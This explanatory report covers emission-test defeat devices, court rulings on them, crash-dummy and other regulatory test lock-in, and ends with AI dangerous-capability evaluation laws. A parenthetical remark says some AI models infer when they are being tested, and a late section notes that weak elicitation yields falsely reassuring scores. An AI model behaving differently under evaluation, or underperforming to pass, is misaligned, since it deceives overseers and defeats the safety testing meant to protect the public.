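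*A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) reports that EPA discovered the problem through research testing rather than routine checks. About 470,000 cars from the 1991 to 1995 model years had emitted an estimated 100,000 tons of extra carbon monoxide. General Motors maintained that it had broken no rule, but in 1995 it agreed to pay an $11 million penalty, recall the cars at a cost of about $25 million and spend up to $8.75 million on projects to reduce pollution.

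The computer in these Cadillacs responded to the air conditioning control, which happened to be off during the test, rather than trying to detect the test itself. The American definition still covered it because that definition does not require an intent to deceive the regulator. The same programming might have been lawful if the test had been run with the air conditioning on, since the result would then have included the extra carbon monoxide.

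The makers of heavy diesel engines saved fuel in a similar way. Laboratories tested these engines on a stand for about 20 minutes, with constant changes of speed and load, whereas a lorry on a motorway runs steadily for hours. When the engine's software detected steady running, it injected the fuel earlier. This made the engine more efficient but combustion hotter, which produces more NOx. Emissions could reach three times the limit.

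Seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel and Volvo, had sold about 1.3 million such engines over a decade. EPA estimated that the engines would emit 1.3 million extra tons of NOx in 1998 alone, equal to the emissions of 65 million additional cars. That October the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, then a record for an environmental case, and to spend about another $1 billion, mostly on developing cleaner engines. They too denied breaking the law. According to He and Jin, the rules had left some areas undefined, and EPA had leverage in the negotiations because it could withhold the certificate an engine needs before sale.

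The settlement also led to better ways of catching defeat devices. The companies had to meet emissions limits across a wide range of engine speeds and loads, and to measure pollution from lorries on the road. West Virginia University developed portable equipment for the road measurements. About fifteen years later, its researchers used equipment of this kind to test two Volkswagens.

### Volkswagen's engineering problem

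Reducing one pollutant from a diesel engine can increase another or use more fuel. Burning fuel at a high temperature with plenty of oxygen reduces soot but creates more NOx. *Exhaust gas recirculation* sends some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature and the NOx but produces more soot and uses more fuel. A filter collects the soot, and the engine must periodically burn extra fuel to clear it.

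Cleaning the exhaust after it leaves the engine has drawbacks too. A *lean NOx trap* stores NOx and needs regular bursts of fuel to turn it into nitrogen. *Selective catalytic reduction* uses a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, and can remove more than 90 percent of NOx once it is hot. Cockerill explains that manufacturers did not want customers to have to refill the AdBlue tank between services. They could fit a larger tank, reduce the NOx leaving the engine or inject less AdBlue. Injecting less AdBlue is the cheapest option, but it leaves the most NOx in the exhaust.

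Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels in the United States, where the NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile (about 43 milligrams per kilometre), roughly a quarter of the European limit for diesel cars at the time. When the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that staff had realised in about 2006 that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limit and attract enough buyers. Instead, they had software written to recognise the test.

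### How the software inferred a test

Because a driving cycle sets the speed for every second, it also determines how far the car should have travelled at any moment. In the American city test, for example, the car covers about 3.6 miles in the first 505 seconds. Volkswagen's software used this regularity in four steps:

1. It recorded the time and distance since the engine started.
2. It compared them with stored upper and lower limits for the official cycles.
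3. While the car stayed between the limits for at least one cycle, and other readings such as temperature also matched, it kept pollution control at full strength.
4. Once the car had left the limits for every cycle, the software switched to a weaker setting for the road.

An ordinary driver might match a cycle for a minute or two by chance, but a traffic light or an empty road would soon break the match. No single reading proved that a test was under way, but together they made a good guess possible. (Some AI models also infer from such clues that they are being tested.)

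The software did not always guess correctly. Around 2012, Volkswagen's engineers investigated parts that were failing in customers' cars and suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system. They made the software also check whether the steering wheel was turning, because it hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software then left test mode more reliably on the road, so some cars polluted more.

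Much of what is publicly known about how this worked comes from computer security researchers. Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, obtained engine software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from car enthusiasts, and compared it with leaked technical documents. The code that checked for a test was labelled "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise, and had room for up to ten test profiles. They then wrote a program to search for such profiles, ran it on 926 versions of engine software and found possible defeat devices in 406.

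Those 406 were versions of software, not car models, and the 926 were not a random sample of cars on the road. The presence of a test profile also does not show how much extra pollution a car emits. As Cockerill explains, an engine computer combines *software*, which sets out the calculations, with a *calibration*, which supplies the numbers for them. The same software can be harmless or unlawful depending on those numbers.

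Contag and colleagues found a cruder device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. About 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the car's computer began to clean the NOx trap less often. The European laboratory cycle lasted less than 20 minutes, so it ended before this change. Fiat Chrysler denied using illegal devices.

### From a road trip to a notice of violation

The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, at a cost of about $70,000. The council's staff expected the cars to do well. They had seen high NOx emissions from European diesels and hoped to show that stricter American rules had produced cleaner ones.

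In the spring of 2013 the university's researchers put portable analysers in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on city streets, motorways and hills in California. They also took the Passat to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was generally at or below the limit except on a steep rural route. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test on the California Air Resources Board's rollers.

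The researchers published these figures in May 2014 without accusing Volkswagen of cheating. California's regulators and EPA began asking the company to explain them. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it offered to update the software in about 500,000 cars. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found they still polluted far too much on the road. EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In early September the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device.

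EPA issued its *notice of violation*, a formal accusation, on 18 September 2015. It alleged that about 482,000 cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit on the road. Later notices added vehicles with larger engines, bringing the American total to nearly 590,000. Volkswagen admitted fitting the software to 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report from July 2026. The report puts the company's fines and compensation at more than €32 billion so far, most of it in the United States.

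### Why the laboratory could not find it

Repeating the official test could never have exposed this software, because any laboratory that followed the protocol would have reproduced the conditions that kept the car in test mode. The more exactly laboratories followed it, the more closely their results would have agreed. The test was repeatable, as the American judges had required of the crash-test dummy, but in this case that protected the manufacturer from detection.

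A laboratory can find such a device by departing from the protocol. California's regulators repeatedly ran the second part of the city test on the rollers, and NOx rose as the test went on. They tried this only because road measurements had made them suspicious. They also needed the legal power to act on a result from outside the official test. The American rules, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a compliance publisher, let EPA look for defeat devices with any driving cycle and conditions that it can reasonably expect in normal use. The manufacturer must then show that its design does not weaken pollution control unnecessarily, and must hand over its algorithms if EPA asks.

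He and Jin similarly conclude that regulators need new kinds of tests because modern defeat devices are much more sophisticated than the early ones. Regulators can use independent research to decide where to look, they add.

### Who answers for it

American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, an engineer for 40 months and a manager for seven years. A Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023 after he confessed.

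The main German trials are in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. In 2025, after nearly four years of hearings, the regional court there convicted four former Volkswagen managers and staff of fraud. It gave two of them prison terms of several years and the other two suspended sentences. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the convictions are not yet final because of an appeal.

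The fifth and last large fraud trial in the series opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the notice of violation. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the illegal device and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million vehicles. The court has scheduled over 150 hearings, the last in December 2028.

In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, in a civil case brought by some 90,000 British owners. Mr Justice Waksman called it "a fundamental subversion of the test", Auto Express reported. Volkswagen settled the owners' claims for £193 million two years later.

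### Thermal windows

Many other diesels reduce exhaust gas recirculation in hot or cold weather. Engineers call the temperature range with full recirculation a *thermal window*. The software reads the air temperature, as many harmless engine functions do, and does not need to detect whether a test is taking place.

The Court of Justice of the European Union examined one such window in three Austrian cases against Volkswagen and its dealers. Exhaust gas recirculation was at full strength between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below an altitude of 1,000 metres, according to *Porsche Inter Auto and Volkswagen* (2022). Outside that temperature range it fell linearly to zero over 10 degrees, and above 1,000 metres it fell to zero over another 250 metres, according to the Court's summary of the cases. European laboratories tested cars at between 20 and 30 degrees, inside the window. At 10 degrees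 the engine would therefore recirculate half as much exhaust gas as in the test, and at 5 degrees none.

Volkswagen disputed these facts. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the company said the window in these cars began at 10 degrees rather than 15, and that recirculation stayed fully active even below that.

Manufacturers say thermal windows protect the engine, and the risk they describe is real. In cold weather, unburned fuel and acids condense inside the recirculation system and mix with soot to form sticky deposits. Cockerill describes how these deposits can jam the valve that controls the flow. A valve stuck open can make the engine jerk or stall. People disagree about how to classify this damage, because the deposits build up slowly, like ordinary wear, but the stall they eventually cause is sudden and could be dangerous.

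Agence Europe's *Advocate General clarifies concept of a diesel engine defeat device* reported an engineer's view, given as evidence in an earlier French case, that using the test setting on the road would cut NOx by up to 50 percent. It would also clog the engine faster and make maintenance more frequent and expensive. If that is right, not using the test setting on the road saved money on maintenance but exposed people to more NOx.

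### The EU Court's rulings, 2020 to 2025

In December 2020, the Court of Justice decided the French case, which involved software that detected the test. Petitjean reported in *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal* that the court held that software is an element of design and that exhaust gas recirculation is part of the emission control system. Manufacturers had hoped that the ban covered only equipment that cleans exhaust gas after it leaves the engine.

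The judges also read the engine exception narrowly. The damage has to be "sudden and exceptional", and the immediate risk of that damage must create a specific hazard while someone is driving. Preventing wear or clogging is not enough, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ein Hersteller darf keine Abschalteinrichtung einbauen* (2020). In *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), the law firm Sidley called this a sharp break from the American interpretation.

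In July 2022 the Court applied this approach to the Austrian thermal windows. It regarded temperatures below 15 degrees as normal in the EU, so the software reduced pollution control in normal use. A manufacturer could rely on the exception only if no other technology available when the car was approved would have avoided the danger. Even then, a device that had to operate for most of the year would be illegal, because the exception would apply more often than the rule.

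This last condition is severe, since it can prohibit a device that prevents accidents. The likely justification is that the manufacturer chose the engine. If a design is safe only with its pollution control turned down for most of the year, the EU judges expect the manufacturer to use a better design rather than rely on an exemption, so manufacturers are not rewarded for using weak parts. The condition is harder on firms whose national authorities had approved such cars for years.

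The next rulings settled who could enforce the ban. In November 2022 the Court let a German environmental group challenge the approval of a thermal window. The public now had a way to contest a particular car's approval, although the city of Paris had failed to get a ruling on the emissions rules themselves. In March 2023, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, the Court held that the approval rules also protect individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation for any loss a prohibited device causes. Carrasco Perera (2023), in *The manufacturer must compensate the purchaser for damage*, considered this the most controversial of the Court's diesel rulings in private law. Mercedes-Benz said it "remains to be seen" how national courts would interpret the judgment (The Jordan Times, *Top EU court lowers hurdles for diesel claims over illegal software*).

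Germany's highest civil court accepted such claims but allowed manufacturers a defence if they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. Volkswagen argued that official approval of its cars should count in its favour. In August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that approval of a vehicle, or even of the device, does not free the manufacturer from liability. The court's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025) explains that approval does not necessarily mean the authority agreed with the manufacturer's view of the device.

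The same ruling allows national courts to limit compensation to 15 percent of the car's price and to deduct an amount for the owner's use of the car, provided the remainder is adequate. Under such a limit, the buyer of a €30,000 car could receive at most €4,500. That may be a fair estimate of the buyer's loss, but the compensation is not designed to cover the harm to everyone else.

For some pollutants, American rules set a numerical guideline for emissions at temperatures between those of the cold and ordinary tests. EPA draws a straight line from the cold-test limit, placed at 25 degrees Fahrenheit, to the ordinary limit at 68. If the cold limit were 10 grams per mile and the ordinary one 4, the guideline halfway between, at 46.5 degrees (8 degrees Celsius), would be 7. EPA may investigate a car that exceeds the guideline. According to the rules that J. J. Keller reproduces, a car automatically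 counts as having a defeat device if its carbon monoxide emissions at these temperatures exceed even the cold limit. A manufacturer can check a design against this line in advance, whereas in Europe it has to predict what weather judges will consider normal.

### The English trial

The High Court in London took a very different view from the EU's judges. About 1.6 million owners of diesels from roughly 2012 to 2018 have sued many manufacturers. The trial began in October 2025 and used 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan to keep the cases manageable. The owners alleged about 40 defeat devices, but alleged that only around seven of them recognised the test. They did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

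In her judgment of 10 July 2026, Cockerill described two extreme positions. The owners argued that, from −15 to 40 degrees Celsius, pollution controls must work much as they do in the test, with very narrow exceptions. On that view, a tiny, momentary reduction in pollution control at −10 degrees would be illegal, and almost every diesel of the period would contain a prohibited device. Some manufacturers wanted such wide discretion that, in her view, they came close to claiming they could do as they liked once a car had passed the test.

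The High Court judge defined a defeat device narrowly, according to the court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The device must sense something about the test, including the boundary of the test conditions, and its purpose must be to make pollution control work better when it senses a test. It must also be intended to make the system behave differently then. Showing that a car's controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. Both sides had agreed that cars of this age did not have to meet the emissions limits outside the approval test.

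The judge was free not to follow the EU Court's contrary 2022 ruling because it came after the United Kingdom had left the EU. *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that she thought the ruling rested on a factual error by the Austrian court and on flawed reasoning.

Her definition avoids outlawing nearly every diesel on the road, but it leaves little use for the exception for engine protection, because a device meant to do better in a test would hardly ever be necessary to protect an engine. That legislators included the exception suggests they expected the definition to cover devices with innocent purposes, and meant to decide separately which of them to allow. Her definition also makes owners prove what the manufacturer intended, when the best evidence is usually in the manufacturer's files. In effect, the English judge treated most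 of the disputed settings as lawful design for the test, while the EU Court would treat many of them as prohibited unless the manufacturer could justify them.

The owners lost most of their claims. The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan. She found prohibited devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents owners. The Mercedes device manipulated the target temperature of the engine coolant until a software update removed it in December 2015. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that the judge nevertheless found the device had not made pollution control less effective. The Peugeot-Citroën device changed how the engine injected fuel.

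The judge also considered what would happen if a higher court rejected her definition. Most of the allegations would still fail, either because the device worked only outside normal driving conditions or because the owners had not proved that it weakened pollution control. But more would succeed, including at least one against each manufacturer. She took "normal" to mean conditions that drivers meet commonly and regularly, rather than any they might meet somewhere in the EU. Like the EU Court, she limited the exception to immediate risks of engine damage that create a specific hazard on the road, and required the manufacturer to prove that it applied.

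The judge did hold that owners can sue for damages over a prohibited device, even though the emissions rules do not expressly give them that right. The ruling also affects roughly 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers.

On 8 October 2026 the judge refused the owners permission to appeal, so they would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers say they intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The manufacturers have asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, which the owners warned their insurance might not cover (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

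The High Court is now considering compensation for the few defeat devices it found. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported the company's argument that the drivers of its cars had not lost any money.

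## Lock-in: why outdated tests stay in force

EPA knew from the start that its city driving cycle was slower than the drive it was recorded from, because it had slowed the recording to suit its equipment. It still used the cycle for 24 years before adding a test of faster driving. *Lock-in* is the persistence of a test after its faults are known, because law, investment and past data depend on it. Long use alone doesn't prove lock-in, since a regulator can be right to keep an imperfect test if the alternatives measure the harm no better, or if a better one would prevent too little harm to justify the cost of switching. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a regulator starting today, with no laboratories, records or approved products to protect, would choose the same test. If not, the test remains only because of the cost of switching, and somebody ought to have compared that cost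 with the harm a better test would prevent.

### What holds an old test in place

A regulator that has written a test into law must change the law to replace it. In the US that means publishing a proposal, answering comments and perhaps defending the result in court, as NHTSA had to in *Chrysler*. A new crash dummy needs two rules, one to define it and another to require its use. Work on one dummy representing a six-year-old child began in 1989. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) defined it eleven years later and left its use in safety standards to separate rules. Small repairs can take just as long. In 2014 car manufacturers petitioned for changes to the small female dummy, whose chest jacket fitted badly and was hard to obtain. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) made the changes,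 but a new president's freeze on regulations delayed them until March (NHTSA notice, 2025).

Equipment is another obstacle to replacing a test. Laboratories own dummies, sleds and rollers built for the existing test, and their technicians know how to use them. A new test makes some of that equipment and expertise useless.

Old results also lose much of their value when the test changes. Researchers can interpret a dummy's chest reading only because they have compared readings from that type of dummy with injuries to human bodies. A new dummy needs new comparisons and new limits, and its results can't be compared directly with those from older cars.

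International harmonisation makes outdated tests harder to replace. Many countries base their vehicle rules on shared United Nations regulations, so a manufacturer can use one approval in dozens of markets. A country that improves its test alone gives up some of that benefit, while a joint change needs the support of many governments.

Finally, firms whose products already pass have paid to meet the current test. A new test would cost them more, and their products might fail it. Most of the people it would protect don't know that they would benefit, and they rarely send comments to a regulator.

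### How an average man became the standard adult

General Motors developed the Hybrid III dummy in 1976 as a research tool. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration added it to the federal regulations in 1986 as an alternative to an older dummy, but did not make it compulsory for frontal tests until 1997. *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a Government Accountability Office report, notes that the dummy's weight of 78 kilograms is no longer average because American men have become heavier.

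NHTSA added the small female Hybrid III in 2000, after air bags had killed small women. The dummy weighs 49 kilograms and represents a woman at the 5th percentile, so only one woman in 20 was smaller when designers set its size. They made it largely by shrinking the male dummy, so it lacks the wider hips and lower centre of gravity of most women. Its injury limits are also largely scaled from male ones. No federal crash test uses a dummy of average female size. NHTSA reasons that a small woman and an average man bracket many people's sizes. By weight, the average American woman, at 73 kilograms, is closer to the male dummy than to the small female one.

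NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022) sets out where each size of adult dummy sits. (The side tests use different models from the Hybrid III, in the same two sizes.)

| Test | Driver's seat | Other seat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard, full frontal | Male in some crashes, small female in others | Same size in front passenger seat |
| Legal standard, offset frontal | Small female | Small female in front passenger seat |
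| Legal standard, side barrier | Male | Small female in rear |
| Legal standard, side pole | Male in some crashes, small female in others | None |
| Star rating, frontal | Male | Small female in front passenger seat |
| Star rating, side barrier | Male | Small female in rear |
| Star rating, side pole | Small female | None |

The legal standard therefore does include tests with a female dummy in the driver's seat, despite the common complaint that federal tests never do. The complaint is fairer about the star ratings, where two of the three tests use only a male dummy as the driver. NHTSA told GAO that its arrangement covered a wide range of people without the expense of more crash tests.

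Other gaps affect both sexes. No frontal test puts a dummy in the back seat. The male dummy sits halfway along the seat track and the small female dummy sits as far forward as possible, though research cited by GAO found that most people sit in neither position. Neither dummy measures forces on the lower legs.

### How much more often women are hurt

A 2013 NHTSA study of crashes since 1975 estimated that women in the front seats were 17 percent more likely to die than men in similar crashes. Many of those cars had no air bags. GAO reports that a 2022 update put the gap at 19.9 percent in cars from model years 1960 to 1999 but only 2.9 percent in those from 2015 to 2020. The second figure has a margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so the gap in the newest cars could be zero or above 12 percent. However, *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and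 Bass, 2024) still found a risk about 12 percent higher for women among 25-year-olds in passenger cars in crashes from 2010 to 2020.

The difference is clearer for injuries that people survive. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) used 22 years of NHTSA's crash investigations to compare women's and men's odds of 25 kinds of injury in six types of crash. The *odds* of an injury are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The study adjusted for up to 23 other factors, such as seat belt use, change of speed and vehicle weight. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 comparisons, and men had them in none. Chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results, split between the sexes.

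In frontal crashes, women's odds of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, were 46 percent higher than men's, and their odds of such an injury to the legs or feet were 62 percent higher. The differences in serious injuries overall and in deaths in frontal crashes could have been due to chance. About 68 percent of the people in the data lacked at least one relevant measurement, which the researchers estimated statistically, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern of higher injury odds for women.

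Earlier studies found larger gaps. Craig and colleagues cite a 2019 study, by Jason Forman and others, of belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. Women's odds were 2.4 times men's for moderate or worse injuries and 3.8 times for ankle injuries, but the study adjusted for fewer factors.

Some of the gap in injury risk between women and men comes from the cars they drive and the crashes they have. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20 percent of the men who crashed were in pickups, compared with less than 5 percent of the women, and that women were more often in the vehicle that was struck. In frontal crashes generally, women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. When the comparison was limited to crashes in which an air bag fired and a difference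 in vehicle size would have mattered little, women were still twice as likely to have a moderate injury, but the gap for serious injuries almost disappeared. Women's risk of a moderate leg injury was still more than two and a half times men's.

A later IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, used records from 13 states for 2017 to 2023 and covered only belted SUV drivers who collided head-on with another passenger vehicle. Women's odds of serious or fatal injury were 17 percent higher than men's. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, they were 11 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

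Craig and colleagues adjusted for the type of car, which is right if the aim is to learn whether the same crash hurts women more than men. But they also adjusted for height and body mass, so their estimates leave out any extra risk that women face because they are shorter. Detecting that risk is part of the purpose of a small dummy.

These studies do not show that tests based on a male body have made women's safety lag behind men's. In the 2021 study, good crash ratings generally helped women at least as much as men. The most consistent remaining gap is in leg injuries, which neither Hybrid III dummy in the federal tests can measure. The lack of lower-leg sensors is better evidence of lock-in than the sex of the dummy in the driver's seat. NHTSA recognised the problem in 2002 and sought comments on adding the sensors, but took that rulemaking no further.

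The case for an average-sized female dummy is stronger for whiplash. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested two car seats that had protected men and women differently in real crashes. At 16 kilometres per hour, average female and male dummies moved noticeably differently, so results for one could not substitute for results for the other. The study tested only two seats, but tests using only a male dummy would have missed this difference.

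### The replacement that is almost ready

NHTSA's new small female dummy, the THOR-05F, has sensors in the lower legs and a design based on female bodies. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built the first prototypes between 2015 and 2018. In *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*, Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026) scored the THOR-05F and the Hybrid III small female dummy on how far their responses differed from those of human bodies in laboratory impacts. The THOR-05F averaged 1.21 and the Hybrid III 2.66, where lower is better. For the chest, the scores were 1.50 and 4.25.

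Some of the delay had a good technical reason. A violent test in the rear-seat position bent the ribs of the first version of the dummy and broke its instruments, and strengthening the chest tends to make it behave less like a human one. The redesigned dummy withstood the same test and was almost as realistic as the first. NHTSA then ran 570 tests with three dummies at four laboratories to show that the dummies' readings agreed, the kind of proof the *Chrysler* judges had wanted.

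In November 2025 the government published the design so that manufacturers could buy the dummy. No rule yet required car companies to use it, although NBC News titled its story *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. The story said that nobody expected the dummy in new-car testing until 2027 or 2028. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) lists the injury limits and seating instructions as unfinished, and without them a laboratory can't turn the dummy's readings into a pass or fail.

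The male version shows how much longer the legal stage can take. NHTSA began work on it in the mid-1980s, proposed adding it to the regulations in September 2023, and was still considering the comments in 2026. Euro NCAP, which does not need to amend a law, has used a version of it since 2020.

A bill in Congress, the She DRIVES Act, would set deadlines for adopting new dummies, the first of them 15 days after it became law. It reached the Senate's calendar in July 2025 and had gone no further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 161*. A deadline could shorten the wait for a decision but wouldn't provide the missing injury data.

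### When a harsher test breaks the rule

A fixed test can also stay in place because the law accepts no substitute. In early 2024, after the Daihatsu scandal, Japan's transport ministry told other manufacturers to check their certification records. In June, Toyota reported irregularities in tests of seven models. For about three months, it stopped making the three that were still in production. In July, the ministry found problems in seven more models and ordered Toyota to reform its procedures.

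Toyota said that some of its tests had been stricter than the rule. In a rear-impact test for fuel leaks, engineers used a moving barrier of 1,800 kilograms instead of the 1,100 specified by the Japanese rule. At the same speed, the heavier barrier carries 64 percent more energy. In a pedestrian test, they fired a dummy head at the bonnet at 65 degrees instead of 50, which Toyota considered more severe. Other violations could not be defended as stricter testing. When one Lexus engine fell short of its target power in a test, engineers adjusted the control software until it reached the target.

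In Toyota's defense, the law exists to protect people, and a fuel tank that survives the heavier impact will almost certainly survive the lighter one. Engineers would learn little from destroying another car to repeat the test. Punishing the company may also discourage others from testing beyond the minimum. American self-certification is more flexible, since a manufacturer may rely on a simulation or an engineering analysis, as GAO notes.

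A test that is harsher in one respect is not always harder to pass. A severe crash may trigger an air bag promptly, while a milder one may trigger it late or not at all. American frontal standards therefore require a car to pass at every speed in a range, not just the highest. Similarly, a dummy head that strikes the bonnet at a shallower angle might slide into a hard edge that it would miss at a steeper one. If manufacturers could decide which tests were harsher, the authority would have to rely on their judgment, which it is supposed to check.

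The ministry was right to treat the tests as violations, because its approval relied on the manufacturer following the stated procedure. The rule could still be improved by letting manufacturers ask in advance to use a different test, with an explanation of why any product that passed it would also pass the official one. The authority could then accept a good substitute openly, and might learn which parts of its test had become outdated.

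### California's flame-retardant sofas

In 1975 California introduced Technical Bulletin 117, a flammability standard for furniture. Among other things, it required the foam inside a sofa to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. The cheapest way to pass was to add flame-retardant chemicals. Manufacturers didn't want to make separate sofas for California, so the chemicals spread across the country. A 2012 study led by the chemist Heather Stapleton found them in 85 percent of 102 American sofas.

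The test was a poor proxy for a real furniture fire because it exposed bare foam to the flame. On a real sofa the cover catches fire first, and burning fabric makes a far larger flame than the one in the test. Experiments with complete furniture found little or no benefit from the treated foam. The flame retardants also escaped into household dust, which small children swallow. Researchers linked one widely used group, the PBDEs, to hormone disruption and harm to children's development. After the American manufacturer stopped making the main PBDE mixture for foam in 2004, furniture makers switched to other flame retardants because the test had not changed.

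California lawmakers repeatedly rejected bills to change the state's furniture flammability standard after heavy lobbying by the chemical industry. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune revealed that Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that had campaigned for flame retardants, was a front for their three largest manufacturers. Governor Jerry Brown then told state officials to rewrite the standard. The 2013 version replaced the open-flame test with one that checks whether a smouldering cigarette sets the materials alight. Furniture makers can usually pass this test without adding flame retardants. The new standard became compulsory in 2015, and Congress made it the national standard in 2021.

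Bad publicity helped change the bulletin, but so did several conditions that don't hold for the crash dummy. A state agency could change the bulletin without a vote of the legislature. A suitable cigarette test already existed. Furniture makers, who had to pass the test, had no stake in the chemicals and could save money by leaving them out. The main losers were the chemical companies, one of which sued unsuccessfully. A new crash dummy, by contrast, costs every car manufacturer money and may reveal faults in cars that now pass.

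The drawback of the change is that foam no longer has to resist a match or a candle. Officials accepted this because smouldering cigarettes cause more deaths in furniture fires than open flames do, and the old test had offered little protection from flames.

### The case for leaving tests alone

If a test changes while engineers are developing a car, they have to redo finished work and spend some of their effort learning the new procedure instead of protecting people. A fixed number also lets companies know in advance what the law requires, which has some value even when the number becomes outdated, as the compute thresholds in AI laws may.

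An IIHS spokesman told Newsday that its researchers were confident the dummies they used were doing a good job. IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* argues that putting a female dummy in the driver's seat would not automatically make women safer. This argument is reasonable for injuries the existing dummies measure, but it doesn't apply to lower-leg injuries.

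Regulators can make it easier to switch tests by running the old and new ones side by side. NHTSA plans to crash the same car models with both the old and new small female dummies, so that it can relate the new readings to the old ones before setting limits. This takes time, but past results keep some of their value.

Frequent changes can also favour firms close to the regulator, because those firms learn about a new test early and help to write it. When NHTSA adopted a dummy representing a six-year-old child in 2000, an industry task force had guided its development for years. Applied Safety Technology Corporation complained in its comments on the rule that the official drawings left out the shapes of many parts, so a competitor could not build the dummy from them. NHTSA owned no moulds to share, but for six months it let any interested company measure a finished dummy.

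## What AI laws now require of evaluations

The new laws on advanced AI models require developers to look for dangerous abilities, but usually let each developer decide how to test and which result would be too dangerous. For crash tests, by contrast, lawmakers specified the test in such detail that regulators later struggled to change it.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model could cause catastrophic harm, such as through a biological or cyber attack, or give someone serious help in causing it. For example, a tester builds a copy of a small company's computer network, gives the model ordinary hacking tools and tells it to steal a particular file. The model gets ten attempts, and the tester counts how many succeed without help. The protocol fixes the network, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. The threshold might be five successes, and a developer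 whose model exceeds it has to add safeguards before release.

In this kind of test, a low score is reassuring. An AI developer can therefore get a good result by testing badly, for instance by giving the model poor tools or too little time, whereas a car maker has to design a car that performs well in a crash. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, which is the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out the model's best performance.

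A law on such tests can settle who has to test, who runs the test, which protocol they follow, which threshold applies and what happens after a bad result. Standard 208 settles nearly all of this for cars. The AI measures settle much less:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Who tests | Protocol and threshold | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general models | The provider, often with outside evaluators | The provider chooses, within general quality rules | The provider must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model |
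| California and New York laws | Law (New York's takes effect in January 2027) | Developers of models above a compute threshold | The developer | The developer chooses and publishes | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Illinois law | Law from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As above | The developer, with an outside auditor | As above | As above |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | As above, in three tiers | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest | The developer chooses, above a federal minimum | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order |
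| Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary standard that supports compulsory registration | Public generative AI services | The provider or a hired tester | Fixed numbers, but for content | The service may not get registered |

### Europe: a duty to test, without a fixed test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the most demanding evaluation duty now in force. It applies to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, those that can do many kinds of task and are powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

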